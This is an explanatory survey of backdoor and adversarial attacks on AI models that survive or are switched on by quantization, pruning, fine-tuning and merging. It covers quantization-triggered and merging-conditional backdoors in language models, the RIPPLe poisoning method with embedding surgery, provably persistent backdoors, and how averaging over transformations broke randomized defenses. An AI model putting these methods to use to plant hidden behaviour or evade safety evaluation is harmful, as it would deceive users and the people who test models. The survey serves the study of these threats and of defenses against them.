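# Attacks on AI models that survive many kinds of quantization, pruning, fine-tuning and merging

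## How models are changed after release, and what it means for an attack to survive

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download and run. Before using one, many people compress it to fit their hardware, train it further on their own data, or combine it with another model. Any such change to the weights is a transformation. Since at least 2021, researchers have shown that someone who controls a model before release can plan for the transformations users will apply later. Some attacks plant a hidden behavior that survives the transformation. Others make the published model look harmless and rely on the transformation to bring out the bad behavior.

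An attacker who publishes a model does not know which transformation its users will apply. The more ambitious attacks are therefore designed to work across a whole family of transformations, such as all common 4-bit quantization methods.

### From publication to deployment

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, counted 2,669,509 public model repositories on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, on February 28, 2026. A typical model there starts as a set of full-precision weights, meaning 16- or 32-bit numbers. The developer publishes them with benchmark scores, and people who check the model's quality or safety usually test this version. A user then downloads the model, transforms it and uses the result. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, designed their attack for this sequence. The attacker promotes the full-precision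 model using its good scores, and the user later transforms it on their machine.

In *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026) use the term "validation-deployment gap" for the mismatch between the weights that are tested and the weights the user runs. They do not assume that every organization has this gap, and repeating the tests on the final version closes it.

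*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that, among the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, quantized models made up 12.2% of downloads in 2025, up from 3.8% in 2024. Merged models accounted for 1.3%. These figures probably understate how often people run modified models, since download logs don't record changes users make afterwards. The paper also describes a new layer of intermediaries who repackage other people's models, often by quantizing them. Three such groups accounted for over 22% of recent downloads. An intermediary who quantized a compromised model without knowing it was compromised would pass the result on to everyone who used their version.

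A model can have several generations of derived models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced the family trees of 1.86 million models. In its snapshot, IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 descendants over five generations. Thirteen of its eighteen direct offspring were quantizations and five were fine-tunes. On average, a derived model's description page is about half as long as its parent's.

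### The transformations

Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits. The weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take up about 16 GB at 16 bits each and about 4 GB at 4 bits, so only the 4-bit version can fit on a handheld device with 6 to 8 GB of memory. The simplest methods work on small blocks of weights. They divide every weight in a block by the block's largest absolute value, called the scale, and round each result to the nearest entry in a fixed list. To use the model, the software multiplies the rounded values by the scale. For example, a block might have four weights, and the list might be −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. (A real 4-bit format has up to sixteen values.) If the largest weight is 0.80, the scale is 0.80.

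| Original weight | Divided by 0.80 | Nearest allowed value | Weight after quantization | Quantization error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1.000 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| −0.30 | −0.375 | −0.5 | −0.40 | −0.10 |
| 0.10 | 0.125 | 0.0 | 0.00 | −0.10 |
| 0.44 | 0.550 | 0.5 | 0.40 | −0.04 |

The block 0.80, −0.22, −0.19, 0.58 would also quantize to the same four numbers. Many full-precision models share one quantized version, and Dardini and colleagues prove that two such models can behave differently before quantization. An attacker could therefore change how the full-precision model behaves without changing the quantized model the user will run.

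Quantization methods that round by a fixed rule, most commonly LLM.int8(), NF4 and FP4, need no data and little computing, so users run them on their own computers. Others, such as GPTQ and AWQ, use a sample of text, called calibration data, to choose low-precision weights that keep the model's outputs close to the original's. They need more computing, and Egashira and colleagues note that usually one party quantizes the model and shares the result. Users also pick the number of bits and the block size. Every method leaves some discrepancy from the original model. Until recently, researchers studied this discrepancy mainly as a loss of quality, according to *Mind the Gap* (2025), a paper on attacking GGUF, a popular format for running models on ordinary computers.

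Pruning removes weights, and unstructured pruning removes them one by one. *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) breaks unstructured pruning into two steps: give each weight an importance score, then set the weights with the lowest scores to zero. Magnitude pruning uses the absolute value as the score. At 50% sparsity, where half the weights are removed, magnitude pruning would zero −0.30 and 0.10 in the block above. The Wanda algorithm multiplies each weight's absolute value by the strength of its input on calibration data. If the input strength were 5 for the third weight and 1 for the others, the scores would be 0.80, 0.30, 0.50 and 0.44, and Wanda would zero −0.30 and 0.44. A third algorithm, SparseGPT, also adjusts the remaining weights to make up for the missing ones.

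Structured pruning removes whole groups of weights, such as entire layers. It suits hardware better but tends to lose more accuracy or require retraining. Unstructured pruning usually needs no retraining, which makes it attractive to someone preparing a model at home. vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, includes all three of the algorithms described above. A compromise called 2:4 pruning zeroes two of every four neighboring weights, a regular pattern that some chips can use to run faster. Users can prune only so much before the model stops being useful. Wanda and SparseGPT are commonly set to remove half the weights, but magnitude pruning at that level reduced an unattacked Qwen model's scores to 0% on several benchmarks.

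Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new data to adapt it to a task. Full fine-tuning updates all the weights, while parameter-efficient fine-tuning updates or adds only a small number. The effect on the weights is hard for an attacker to predict because it depends on the user's data. Fine-tuning can also weaken the safety behavior of instruction-tuned models without an attacker, even when the training samples are harmless, as Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*. Bad behavior after a transformation is therefore weak evidence of an attack until someone has tested an unattacked model after the same transformation.

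Adapters are the usual form of parameter-efficient fine-tuning, and *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) documents their wide adoption for generative models. The common type, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and learns a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, the correction has about 131,000 numbers, under 1% of the 16.8 million in W. People share adapters as small separate files, and users load them onto a base model they already trust. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point to a security consequence in *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments*. In full precision, the user runs W + BA. If the user quantizes the base to Q(W), the model becomes Q(W) + BA, so the same adapter is added to different weights.

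Merging combines two or more models into one without any training. The models normally come from the same base, and the simplest methods take a weighted average of their changes to it. Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the base, 0.80 in one fine-tune and 0.40 in another. An equal merge gives 0.60, because the first model's change of +0.30 is halved to +0.15 and the second's change of −0.10 is halved to −0.05. More elaborate methods first drop part of each model's changes (DARE) or also resolve conflicts of sign between them (TIES). The user chooses the other model, the ratio and the method, hoping, for example, to get one model that is good at both coding and math. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 160 merged derivatives of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

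### Backdoors, success rates and the usual attacker

A backdoor is hidden behavior that appears only under a condition the attacker chose. In the classic version, the condition is a trigger in the input, such as an odd phrase. The trigger can be looser than a fixed string. Li, Liu and colleagues list themes, language switches and long text templates among the forms in the literature.

The standard measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test inputs on which the model shows the behavior the attacker wanted. Studies define success differently. *All-in-One* (Zhan, Egashira and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a transformed model would comply with unsafe requests, and counted as a success every answer that a judging model did not class as a refusal. The pruning study by Egashira and colleagues used the same 300 requests but counted only answers that the judge scored 4 or 5 out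 of 5 for harmfulness, so the two studies' ASRs are not directly comparable. The starting point also matters, because an ordinary Llama-3.1-8B model already scored 7% by the looser measure.

Most of this research assumes an attacker who has the full weights before release, can train them at will, and can run the public quantization, pruning and merging tools to see how they change the model. After release, the attacker has no control over the model or the tools, and the user decides whether to transform the model, by which method and with which settings. This assumption is generous to the attacker in one respect, since training a model that people will want to download takes substantial resources. Other work considers weaker attackers, some of whom can only slip bad examples into someone else's training data or upload data to a company's fine-tuning service. The attacker that Li, Zhu and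 colleagues study controls only an adapter and cannot change the base model.

What an attacker knows about how a model will be changed can vary independently of what the attacker controls. Dardini and colleagues distinguish an outsider, who publishes to a public hub and can only target common defaults, from an insider at a vendor or integrator, who knows in advance which quantizer the target will use. An outsider has to guess, so the results that matter are those on transformations the attacker did not simulate while building the attack.

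### Two senses of surviving

A persistent backdoor works in the released model and still works after the user transforms the model. In a transformation-activated attack, the released model behaves normally, and the malicious behavior lies dormant in the weights until the user transforms them. For merging, Chen and colleagues call these "merging-resistant" and "merging-conditional" backdoors.

A persistent backdoor has to keep working after the weights are rounded or averaged, whereas a transformation-activated attack needs a small shift in the weights to flip a particular behavior while barely affecting the model's general ability. Someone who guesses a persistent backdoor's trigger can expose it in the published file, but if a transformation-activated attack works as intended, no prompt will elicit the behavior from that file, because the behavior appears only after the weights are changed.

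An attack can require both a transformation of the model and a trigger in the prompt. In one experiment by Zhan and colleagues, the released model answered in English whatever the prompt. After a transformation, it answered in Chinese when the prompt contained the words "In arcane parlance" and mostly in English otherwise.

Zhan and colleagues write the goal of a transformation-activated attack as one objective:

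$$\min_{\theta}\; L_{\text{benign}}(\theta) + \sum_{T \in F} \lambda_T \, L_{\text{malicious}}(T(\theta))$$

Here θ is the released weights, F is the family of transformations the attacker plans for, and T(θ) is the weights after the user applies transformation T. The benign loss is low when the released model behaves well. The malicious loss is low when the transformed model does what the attacker wants, and λ sets how much each transformation counts. Training minimizes the sum, so the attacker is looking for one set of weights that is harmless as published and harmful after every T in F. For a persistent backdoor, the first term would also be a malicious loss, and good behavior would be required only on inputs without the trigger.

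An attacker can't compute this sum over every real tool and setting at every training step, so they may instead use simulated perturbations, which are changes to the weights that take less compute than running the real tools.

### How general an attack is

What separates one attack from another is largely the size of F. Four degrees are useful for comparing them:

1. One known transformation. The attacker knows the exact method and settings, as Dardini's insider might.
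2. One method with unknown settings. The attacker expects Wanda pruning, say, but not the sparsity or the calibration data. This is harder than it sounds. Zhan and colleagues trained a model to insert a brand name into its answers after a transformation, and its ASR was 2% when Wanda removed 10% of the weights and 98% when it removed 30%.
3. Several methods of one kind. Egashira and colleagues aimed at LLM.int8(), NF4 and FP4 together in their 2024 attack, and at three pruning algorithms in the later one.
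4. Several kinds at once. Zhan and colleagues targeted thirteen methods spread over quantization, pruning and merging.

An attack that survives many methods of one kind, such as quantization, does not necessarily survive another kind, such as pruning. Zhan and colleagues rebuilt two earlier attacks. The one made for quantization had an attack success rate (ASR) of 96% under NF4 quantization but 1% under Wanda pruning. The one made for pruning had an ASR of 67% under Wanda and 8% under NF4.

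A claim that an attack covers a family can also mean either that it succeeds on every member or that it succeeds on average. For the attack of Zhan and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B, the mean ASR for unsafe requests over the thirteen methods is 78%. The rates range from 98% for one merging method down to 11% for the quantization format GGUF Q4_K_M, compared with 6% for the model before any transformation. An attacker who publishes one model to thousands of strangers may be satisfied with that average, but the attack has little effect on a user who has chosen that GGUF format.

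The attacker's training method affects which of the two results. The sum in the objective rewards a good average, so the attack can do poorly against one modification if it does well against the others. Earlier attacks on model inputs similarly averaged over random transformations. Chen and colleagues train against the worst case instead. At each step, their method searches for the merge that would make the backdoor hardest to activate, then adjusts the weights so that the backdoor activates even after that merge. The 2024 attack by Egashira and colleagues guarantees the planned result for three quantization methods by keeping every weight inside a range that each method rounds to the same malicious result as before. The guarantee covers only the methods for which the attacker worked out the ranges.

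## Adversarial inputs that work through random transformations

Researchers were already averaging over transformations in attacks that alter a model's input rather than its weights. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, and the altered picture usually looks unchanged to a person. To keep the change hard to see, researchers limit how much any pixel may change to a budget ε, commonly 8 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255.

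To find the changes, the attacker uses the model's loss, a number that grows as the model's score for the true label falls. The gradient of the loss shows, for each pixel, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. The attacker moves every pixel a small step in the harmful direction, trims any change that exceeds the budget, and repeats. This procedure is projected gradient descent (PGD), and it searches for the solution to

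$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(f(x+\delta),\, y)$$

where f is the model, x the image, y its true label and δ the change.

Examples made this way often stop working after a small rotation or a change of size, so defenders tried transforming each incoming image at random. The attacker then cannot know which version the model will receive.

### Optimizing against the average

The method that defeated most of these defenses came from researchers who wanted to fool cameras. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, were looking for objects that a classifier would get wrong from any angle. Their method, expectation over transformation (EOT), replaces the loss on one image with the average loss over a distribution D of transformations t:

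$$\max_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim D}\big[L(f(t(x+\delta)),\, y)\big]$$

The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the attacker can estimate it by sampling. At each step, they draw a few new transformations, apply each one to the current image, compute a gradient through each, and update the image using the average gradient. The objective has the same form as the one for transformation-activated attacks, except that the attacker adjusts the input instead of the weights.

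Suppose an image has two pixels, which the attacker can change by amounts a and b, each at most 1 up or down. The margin is the true label's score minus the highest wrong label's score, and the model errs when it drops below zero. A defense picks one of two transformations with equal odds. The margin is 1.5 − 3a + b under the first and 1.5 + a − 3b under the second. Raising the first pixel therefore helps the attacker under the first transformation and hurts under the second, while raising the second pixel does the opposite.

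| Attack | Change (a, b) | Margin, first transformation | Margin, second transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Tuned to the first | (+1, −1) | −2.5 | 5.5 |
| Tuned to the second | (−1, +1) | 5.5 | −2.5 |
| Tuned to the average | (+1, +1) | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The average margin is 1.5 − a − b, so following the averaged gradient raises both pixels, and the resulting image narrowly fools the model whichever transformation the defense applies. If both margins had started at 2.5, the attacker would have needed a budget of more than 1 per pixel to fool the model under both transformations, although an attack tuned to either one would still have worked against that one within the original budget. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues found in practice that a wider set of transformations generally required a larger change to the image.

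"Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" tested expectation over transformation (EOT) on 1,000 photographs, with a randomly chosen wrong label as the target for each. Under random rescaling, rotation, shifts, brightness changes and noise, the classifier gave the target label in 96.4% of views on average. For simulated 3D objects with altered surfaces, the average was 83.4%. A 3D-printed turtle made with EOT was also photographed from 100 viewpoints, and the classifier labeled it a rifle in 82 of the photographs and a turtle in two. The simulation only approximated the effects of lighting, camera noise and printing errors, so the attack carried over to conditions that had not been simulated exactly.

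### The first randomized defenses

In 2018 Xie and colleagues proposed a defense that resizes each 299-pixel-wide image to a random width between 299 and 330 pixels and places it at a random position in a 331-pixel frame. This gives about 12,500 combinations of size and position. The defended model still classified 32.8% of images correctly under an attack optimized over a small fixed set of these combinations. Xie and colleagues wrote that an attack over many more combinations would be computationally "impossible".

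Athalye, Carlini and Wagner carried out that attack in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) by sampling patterns with EOT, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to 0%. It fell to 0% even when they counted the attack on an image as successful only if the model misclassified the image on all ten draws. The earlier attack had overfitted to its fixed set of patterns.

Stochastic activation pruning, a defense by Dhillon and colleagues, adds randomness inside the network. On every run, it sets a random selection of each layer's outputs to zero, with odds that depend on their size, and scales up the rest. Dhillon and colleagues had tested it only against an attack that takes a single gradient step. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used an attack that takes many steps and averages ten gradients at each one. The CIFAR-10 classifier, which sorts small pictures into ten classes, was 95% accurate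 on clean images without the defense and only slightly less accurate with it. The averaged attack reduced the defended classifier's accuracy to 9% when pixels could change by up to about 4 brightness levels, and to 0% when they could change by up to about 8.

In both cases the attacker knew the model, the defense and the distribution of the defense's random values, but not the values themselves. Keeping those values secret was not enough to protect the model. Of the nine defenses in the study, seven relied on gradients being missing, random or otherwise useless to an attacker. The attacks fully broke six of those and partly broke the seventh.

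### The barrage of random transforms

One response was to add far more randomness. Raff et al. (2019), in *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense*, applied many individually weak image transformations together, in random order and with random settings. They reported up to a 24-fold gain in accuracy under attack over previous work. Sitawarin (2022), in *Demystify Random Transform Defenses*, gives the increase as from 1.5% to 36%.

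The designers had used EOT, but some of their transformations, such as JPEG compression, have no useful gradient, so they trained small neural networks to imitate these and took gradients through the imitations. In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) rebuilt the defense on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, where it was 88.1% accurate on clean images. An attack that relied mostly on the imitations reduced accuracy to 52.3%. An attack that used exact gradients wherever they existed, and imitations only for the rest, reduced it to 25.2%.

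The networks imitated the transformations so poorly that the attack worked better when it treated the transformations as doing nothing, which left accuracy at 36.5%. Each output pixel of an imitation network could depend only on input pixels fewer than 11 places away, but a random crop can move pixels much further across a 224-pixel image. The original test therefore measured both how hard the defense was to fool and how hard it was to differentiate.

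To test the defense fairly, Sitawarin and colleagues then built the strongest version they could by removing the transformations that have no gradients and automatically tuning the rest for robustness. Their own attack lowered this version's accuracy from 89.0% to 6.3%. Standard EOT lowered it only to 70.8%, which on its own would make the defense look successful.

The difference came from noise in the gradient estimates. With many transformations, two draws can give very different gradients, and even an average over ten often points the wrong way. Sitawarin and colleagues averaged the model's raw scores before computing the loss, gave more weight to the gradient paths that vary least between draws, and used momentum, which carries over the direction of earlier steps. Momentum alone lowered the model's accuracy to 23%, while the other changes without momentum lowered it to 51%. The full attack's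 results took more than a thousand steps to level off, so the randomness did increase the computation the attacker needed.

On CIFAR-10, the tuned defense kept 29.9% accuracy under the same attack, so random transformations gave some protection there. But adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples and uses no randomness at inference, kept 45.3% on CIFAR-10 and 37.1% on Imagenette. Combining the two defenses gave 41.3% on CIFAR-10 and 8.7% on Imagenette.

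### The trade-off between robustness and accuracy

*On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) found that early defenses that randomly transform inputs failed because they weren't random enough. The published attack on the random-resizing defense had used 30,000 gradient computations per image. Gao and colleagues broke the same defense completely with 200, without averaging gradients over multiple random draws at each step. An ordinary attack already uses a new random draw at each step, so taking many small steps has a similar averaging effect. Explicit averaging helped only against stronger randomness. Against heavy random noise on ImageNet, for instance, it raised the success rate from 34.8% to 40.3% with the same amount of computation.

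Their second argument applies to defenses that are random enough. A model f is invariant to a transformation t if it gives the same answer with and without it, so that f(t(x)) = f(x) for any input x. Users want invariance so that they get correct answers on ordinary images whichever transformation the defense draws. If the model is invariant to every transformation the defense can draw, an attack on the undefended model works unchanged on the defended one. Any protection must come from the cases where the transformation changes the answer, and those cases also cause mistakes on clean inputs.

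They show this in a model simple enough to calculate. Each input is one number, drawn from a bell curve centered at +1 for one class and −1 for the other, both with a standard deviation of 1. The best classifier predicts the class from the input's sign. The defense adds a random number with mean 1 to the input. If the random number also has a standard deviation of 1 and the attacker can move the input by 0.5, their formulas give the following results.

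| Classifier | Accuracy without attack | Share of correct answers that survive attack | Correct under attack overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Defense added, classifier unchanged | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Classifier retrained on shifted inputs | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Retrained, with a vote over many draws | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

The last column, which is the product of the other two, shows that the defended classifier was never right more often under attack than the undefended one. The defense seems to help if one counts only the answers that were right before the attack, but this apparent gain disappears when retraining and voting restore the lost accuracy.

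Gao and colleagues prove that in this setting robustness strictly falls as invariance rises. The proof covers only the simple model, but experiments on real images showed the same trend. They applied up to six transformations from the barrage and fine-tuned the classifier on transformed images. Its accuracy on clean images rose above 90%, and the attack's success rate rose to nearly 100%. They make an exception for randomized smoothing, which adds noise and takes a vote to prove that no attack can alter the answer with a change below a certain size.

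### Random numerical precision

While the trade-off above concerns transformations of the image, *2-in-1 Accelerator* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) randomizes the model's numerical precision. For each input, the system picks a precision between 4 and 16 bits and quantizes the model's weights and internal signals to it. The defense relies on a finding from the paper's experiments that adversarial examples made at one precision work poorly against the same network at another. To make them work even less well, the training method chooses a random precision at each step of adversarial training. Whether this also helps against behavior hidden in the weights is a separate question.

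On CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD rose from 51.2% for an adversarially trained full-precision network to 65.2% when switching precision at random. These attacks used precisions drawn at random from the defender's own list. Fu and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack that optimizes against the average output of all the precisions. This is EOT, with the average computed exactly because the list is short. It reduced accuracy to 60.1%, still about nine points above the baseline.

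This is a better result than the image defenses achieved, but in the same paper AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks not designed for this defense, lowered accuracy to 54.6%, below the 60.1% under the adaptive attack. The full-precision network scored 47.2% under AutoAttack, so the defense's gain was 7 points instead of 14. The adaptive attack was therefore far from the strongest one possible. The defense's own designers also ran the adaptive test, as was the case with the barrage. They add that the defense shows none of the five warning signs of useless gradients that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner list. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, argue that passing this checklist does not prove a defense works, particularly if the defense injects random noise.

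An earlier experiment suggests that some precisions are so similar that switching between them gives little protection. *Any-Precision Deep Neural Networks* (2019) trained one network to run at several bit-widths and attacked it with a single gradient step. Examples made against the 8-bit version left that version with 73.3% accuracy. On the same examples, accuracy was only one point higher at 4 bits (74.3%) and reached 81.6% at 1 bit.

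### Do adversarial inputs transfer to compressed copies?

The same question matters to anyone who publishes a model that others will compress, since an attacker could craft an input on the public version and use it against all the copies. The evidence on quantization is mixed. Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019), in *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*, found that adversarial inputs transfer very poorly between full-precision and quantized image classifiers, and between different bit-widths. They suggest this is because rounding can erase or enlarge a small change to the input, and because the gradients of two versions can point in different directions. *David and Goliath* (2024) found that transfer from 32-bit models to 16- and 8-bit ones depended heavily on the attack and model.

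In *Breaking TinyML*, by contrast, Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026) found almost no difference between the 8-bit and full-precision versions of an image classifier. They queried the classifier 50,000 times, trained a full-precision imitation on the answers, and made adversarial images against the imitation. Those images cut the 8-bit target's accuracy from 85.3% to 38.0%, and the full-precision version's from 84.8% to 40.2%.

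Part of the disagreement may come from how each team made its copies and its attacks. Bernhard and colleagues used networks trained at low precision, which can differ from each other more than a network differs from its rounded copy. In the work of Fu and colleagues, however, examples transferred poorly even between copies with the same weights. Rounding also flattens a model's gradients, so an attack computed directly on a quantized model may be weak against every model. *Robustness and Transferability of Universal Attacks on Compressed Models* (2020) fits that explanation. It tested universal perturbations, which are single patterns that fool a model on many different images. Patterns made on full-precision or pruned models fooled quantized models at least 67% of the time, but patterns made on quantized models were much less effective against full-precision and pruned models.

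Pruning seems to offer even less protection. The 2020 study found that universal perturbations were about equally effective on a CIFAR-10 classifier and on copies pruned after training. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness of Compressed Deep Learning Models* (2023) generated adversarial images using one network and tested them on several other architectures. The pruned versions were about as vulnerable as the originals.

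An attacker might also want an input that affects only some copies. Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, searched for a 20-token string that, added to a harmful request, would make the 4-bit version of the language model Qwen3-4B comply while the full-precision version refused. On 426 requests not used in the search, the string widened the gap in harmful compliance from 8.2 to 13.6 percentage points. Most of the increase came from the full-precision model refusing more often, as the 4-bit model's compliance rose only from 44.1% to 46.2%. An input can therefore separate the two copies without the attacker modifying the weights, but the effect was weak.

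### Secret keys and limited access

EOT requires the attacker to know the distribution of transformations, so some defenders have tried to hide the transformation behind a secret key. Taran and colleagues, and later AprilPyone and Kiya, trained image classifiers on pictures scrambled with a key and applied the same key at inference. *Blind Pre-Processing* (2018) proposed a keyed preprocessing step concealed in the system's logic, with the rest of the model open to the attacker. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes that attackers can often guess the preprocessing because so few choices are common. It proposes encrypting each 16-byte block of a file with AES before the detector reads it, which leaves far too many possible keys to guess.

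A fixed key sends every query through the same hidden transformation, instead of drawing a new one at random each time. Gao and colleagues note that attackers can infer the preprocessing of a model they can only query, and then compute the average on their own machines, unless the set of transformations changes over time. *Blind Pre-Processing* avoids this by refusing queries from anyone without the key. That is a strong assumption for a public service, and Athalye, Carlini and Wagner hold that any convincing test of a defense should at least let the attacker query it.

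Papers continue to claim robustness against attackers with full access to the model. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a randomized defense, up from a previous best of 71.3%. The test was AutoAttack's mode for randomized models, averaging over 20 draws. In 2022, Sitawarin and colleagues used the same mode and number of draws on their tuned defense, and accuracy stayed at 88.6%, but their own attack reduced it to 6.3%. The 2026 result may hold up, but this test is weak evidence for it.

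Randomness helps more clearly against attackers who see only the model's output scores and must estimate gradients from repeated queries. Noise in the scores makes each estimate less accurate, and averaging it out takes more queries. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) tested several randomized defenses with an attack limited to 1,000 steps per image. Averaging ten answers at each step raised the query limit from 1,000 to 10,000. With averaging, the attack succeeded almost 80% of the time against one older defense and 70% against two others. The paper's own method, which rescales the output scores at random, cut the attacker's success rate by at least about 45%. Forcing attackers to make more queries helps a service that limits or charges for them, even when the attack eventually works.

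Newer defenses against query attacks rely less on chance. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) found that the leading defense of this kind was still vulnerable to adaptive tactics, and proposed distorting the scores so that the attacker's loss jumps instead of changing smoothly. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) notes that averaging removes random noise but not a consistent bias, so its defense steers the attacker's estimates in a wrong direction. But an attacker can also learn a consistent bias, and one of the two adaptive attacks tested in that paper works by estimating the defense's pattern and then exploiting it.

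## Backdoors that remain after quantization, pruning, fine-tuning or merging

An attacker who controls a model's weights before release can train the model to respond to a trigger of their choice, rather than search for inputs that happen to fool it. In the standard method, called BadNets, the attacker adds the trigger to some training examples, gives those examples the attacker's chosen label, and trains as usual.

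This method does not prepare the backdoor for later changes to the weights, but the backdoor often survives them anyway. Fine-tuning changes a weight only if the weight affects the loss on the user's data, which rarely contain the trigger. Quantization and pruning methods are designed to preserve a model's outputs, which tends to preserve the triggered outputs too. But an attacker can't count on this, and the more deliberate attacks add something to make the backdoor survive reliably.

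### Fine-tuning

In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) planted backdoors in BERT, a language model that people download and fine-tune to classify text. The triggers were rare letter strings such as "cf". The attack was meant to make the model, after the user had fine-tuned it, classify any text containing a trigger as positive, non-toxic or not spam, depending on the task.

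The attacker therefore wants weights θ that do well after a process they don't control:

$$\min_{\theta}\; L_P(FT(\theta))$$

Here FT is the user's fine-tuning, and the poisoning loss L_P is low when triggered texts get the attacker's label. Solving this directly would mean simulating the whole of fine-tuning at every step, so Kurita and colleagues looked at the effect of a single step. If the user takes a step of size η to reduce their own loss L_FT, the poisoning loss changes by approximately

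$$-\eta\, \nabla L_P(\theta) \cdot \nabla L_{FT}(\theta)$$

The RIPPLe attack adds a penalty whenever the gradients of the poisoning loss and the user's loss have a negative dot product, because fine-tuning would then weaken the backdoor. For example, if a model has two weights and these gradients are (2, −1) and (−1, 1), the dot product is −3, and a fine-tuning step of size 0.1 raises the poisoning loss by about 0.3. If the user's gradient were (1, 1), the dot product would be 1, and a step of the same size would strengthen the backdoor slightly. An attacker who doesn't know the user's dataset can estimate the user's gradient on a similar public one.

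A second technique, embedding surgery, relies on the triggers being rare. A language model stores a vector, called an embedding, for each word or word fragment. Fine-tuning hardly changes the vector of a word that rarely appears in the user's data. Before running RIPPLe, the attacker replaces the trigger's vector with the average vector of words that strongly suggest the target label, such as "great" and "amazing" for positive reviews.

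The table gives success rates for making negative film reviews look positive. The ranges cover three substitute datasets. "Harsher" fine-tuning used a higher learning rate and smaller batches.

| Attack | Usual fine-tuning, user's data known | Usual fine-tuning, substitute data | Harsher fine-tuning, user's data known | Harsher fine-tuning, substitute data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 14.5–100% | 39.5% | 10.3–25.5% |
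| RIPPLe | 100% | 99.8–100% | 50.5% | 10.3–29.6% |
| RIPPLe with embedding surgery | 100% | 100% | 63.1% | 50.0–55.8% |

Under the usual fine-tuning settings, plain BadNets did as well as the full attack except with one substitute dataset, so the extra techniques mattered most when fine-tuning was harsher. Kurita and colleagues suggest fine-tuning at a learning rate close to the point where training breaks down as a countermeasure, but the harsher settings also lowered an unpoisoned model's accuracy from 92.9% to 90.9%. Against a spam filter, the full attack succeeded only about 60% of the time even under the usual settings, perhaps because spam contains so many other signs that it is spam.

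Where a backdoor is in the network also affects whether it survives. *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021) found that fine-tuning removes backdoors in the higher layers. Its attack therefore plants them in the first layers.

A rare trigger is less useful to an attacker if the user distills the model, which means training a new model to imitate its outputs. The new model doesn't inherit the old weights, and if the user's prompts never contain the trigger, the new model sees no examples of the triggered behavior. The backdoor will then probably be lost.

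### A proof of persistence under gradient descent

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that an attacker can in principle make a backdoor immune to fine-tuning. They call a network with weights w persistent for a loss ℓ if ∇ℓ(w) = 0. Gradient descent on that loss then leaves every weight unchanged, however many steps it takes.

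Their theorem states that for every neural network N of depth d, there is a network N′ of depth d + 1 that computes the same function and is persistent for every loss. N′ therefore keeps any backdoor that N has. N′ is larger than N by at most a constant factor, and an attacker can build it in time proportional to the size of N.

The proof places three copies of N side by side and adds a final node that takes a majority vote. Each copy outputs 0 or 1, and the final node outputs 1 if the three outputs add up to at least 1.5. Suppose all three copies output 1. Changing one weight in a copy can affect only that copy's output, so at worst the sum drops from 3 to 2, and the network still outputs 1. Small changes to the voting node's weights don't alter the result either. Each entry of the gradient measures the effect of changing one weight while the others stay fixed, so every entry is zero.

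This argument relies on hard yes-or-no outputs and on a loss that depends on the weights only through those outputs. It doesn't cover weight decay, a common addition to training that pulls every weight toward zero. It also doesn't cover transformations that change many weights at once. Rounding, for example, would normally alter three identical copies in the same way, so the vote wouldn't correct the errors. Because gradient descent can't change N′ at all, a user would find that the model doesn't learn their task.

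A less drastic construction in the same paper avoids that last problem. Goldwasser and colleagues add a component that checks the input for a valid digital signature, which only someone with the attacker's secret key can produce. The user's data will therefore never contain one. Without a valid signature, the component stays inactive and, with common activation functions, its weights receive no gradient, while the rest of the network can still learn. A backdoor triggered by rare words gets approximately the same protection, because the user's data will seldom contain those words.

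No one without the key can feasibly find this backdoor by querying the model, but someone who inspects the weights might. The paper also constructs backdoors for certain simple networks that, under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient inspection of the weights can reveal. It does not determine how far these backdoors can be made to survive gradient descent.

### Pruning

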